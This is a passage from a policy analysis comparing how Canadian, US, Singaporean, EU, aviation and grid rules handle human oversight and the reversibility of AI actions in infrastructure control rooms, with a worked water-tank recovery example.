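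The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers administrative decisions by about 97 federal institutions, meaning decisions that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department that uses AI to assess a permit application has to comply. The directive does not apply to running a power grid or a water network, or to a company that uses AI to open the gates of a dam.

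Within its field, though, the directive covers advice more fully than the EU's draft guidelines do. It applies when a system only recommends an option, gives an officer a score or summarises the relevant facts, even if the officer makes the final decision. This fits the evidence that advice influences the people who receive it. The EU draft excludes advice on traffic flow from the high-risk rules, partly because the advice changes nothing directly.

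### The December 2025 guidance for operational technology

The most specific official advice for control rooms is the joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025. It is voluntary, so it does not create or override legal duties.

The guidance treats systems that recommend actions differently from systems that actively control equipment. A utility can handle recommendations through its existing process for approving changes. The agencies advise caution with active control because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them", so they would limit its use without a human in the loop. In the earlier inequality, the time needed to detect an error could alone exceed the recovery window.

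Where an AI system does change the control logic, the guidance recommends building in points at which a person intervenes. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the system's state can serve as the trigger. This works only if the trigger leaves the person enough time. The water tank in the earlier example loses 20 cubic metres a minute, its pumps take 20 minutes to restart, and its level reading may be 30 cubic metres too high. If an operator needs 10 minutes to notice the alarm and decide, the trigger has to be a reserve of:

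20 × (10 + 20) + 30 = 630 cubic metres

A full tank has a reserve of only 600, so no trigger would be early enough. The utility would need an automatic backup, a bigger tank or faster pumps.

The agencies also recommend logging the system's inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI an identity in the logs that no person or other machine shares. If an AI assistant shares an operator's account, investigators may be unable to tell which of them opened a breaker. Operators should also know the system's ratio of false alarms to true ones, which matters most when real errors are rare.

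Two other recommendations concern recovery. One is that a utility should define a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that it knows when to restore a system from a backup. This helps with software and settings but not with physical effects. The other is that it should set thresholds for when to stop using the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. This helps keep the adoption of AI itself reversible, provided that operators still have the skills to take over.

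The guidance has no explicit test of reversibility, and it defines risk by probability and magnitude, much as the EU does. But its advice on active control depends on whether people can notice a problem and recover in time, so it is closer to the argument for reversibility than Article 14 is.

### Singapore, the United States, and rules for aircraft and grids

The Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions like permanently deleting data. The framework is voluntary and covers agents in general, so its examples come mostly from office work. A utility would have to decide for itself which switching or pumping actions count as high-stakes or irreversible.

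In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells US federal agencies how to manage "high-impact" AI. The category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, and it includes safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and the electricity grid. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, train the people who use them and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. The memorandum has no separate test for whether an error can be undone. It binds agencies that run dams or air traffic control, but not private utilities.

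Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, does apply to private companies. A company that lets a critical AI system control all or part of an infrastructure facility must adopt a reasonable risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account. The company decides how much human review to require and whether that should depend on reversibility. Because the law covers systems that control a facility, it probably doesn't apply to tools that only advise an operator. New York's reporting order covers such tools but doesn't set a level of human review.

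Regulators of large aircraft base their requirements mainly on the severity of each possible failure's effects. A catastrophic failure, such as one that would destroy the aircraft, must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Severity also partly reflects reversibility, because a failure is classed as more severe if it leaves the crew so overloaded that they can't be relied on to do their work, which makes them less able to recover. Other industries could also judge severity by the harm likely to remain after real operators have responded.

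Grid rules contain something close to a recovery window. NERC's reliability standards, which apply with or without AI, set limits on power flows where exceeding the limit could cause a cascading blackout. Operators who exceed a limit must return below it within the maximum time set for that limit, which can be no longer than 30 minutes. A utility can use this legal deadline in the inequality, although the rule does not specify who must check the action that caused the violation. An AI recommendation that could push flows over such a limit should get prior review if operators could not reliably correct it before the deadline.

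### The same three recommendations under different rules

Canada's directive and Singapore's framework directly tie human decisions to reversibility. The December 2025 guidance and NERC's limits do so indirectly, through the time available for recovery. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the American memorandum and the rules for aircraft depend mainly on how likely and severe the harm would be. The three recommendations from the earlier comparison of principles show how much these differences matter. Because Canada's directive does not apply to a utility, the Canadian column assumes that the utility borrows the directive's descriptions of the four levels.

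| Recommendation | EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines | Canada's level descriptions | Singapore's framework | Earlier cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train order | Article 14 does not apply directly | Level I: no human decision | Probably no approval | No review |
| Line switching | Article 14 applies only if the software is a safety component | Level II: no human decision | Approval if the utility considers it high-stakes | No review |
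| Change of water source | Article 14 probably does not apply | Level IV: a person decides | Approval | Review |

The Canadian descriptions lead to the same results as the cost rule because they combine the size of an impact with how long it lasts. A trivial delay stays at Level I even though nobody can undo it, and a large but correctable risk need not reach Level III. The questionnaire could lead to different results, since a system that used little sensitive data might score too low for its permanent effects to change its level. A utility would therefore do better to use the descriptions than the questionnaire's points.

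Neither the Canadian levels nor Singapore's framework specifies how quickly an action must be undoable to count as reversible. A switching error that takes an hour to correct counts as brief under the Canadian wording, but an overloaded line may fail after 15 minutes. A utility that borrowed either scheme would have to set a recovery window for each type of action and assign a higher level to any action its operators could not reliably undo within that window.
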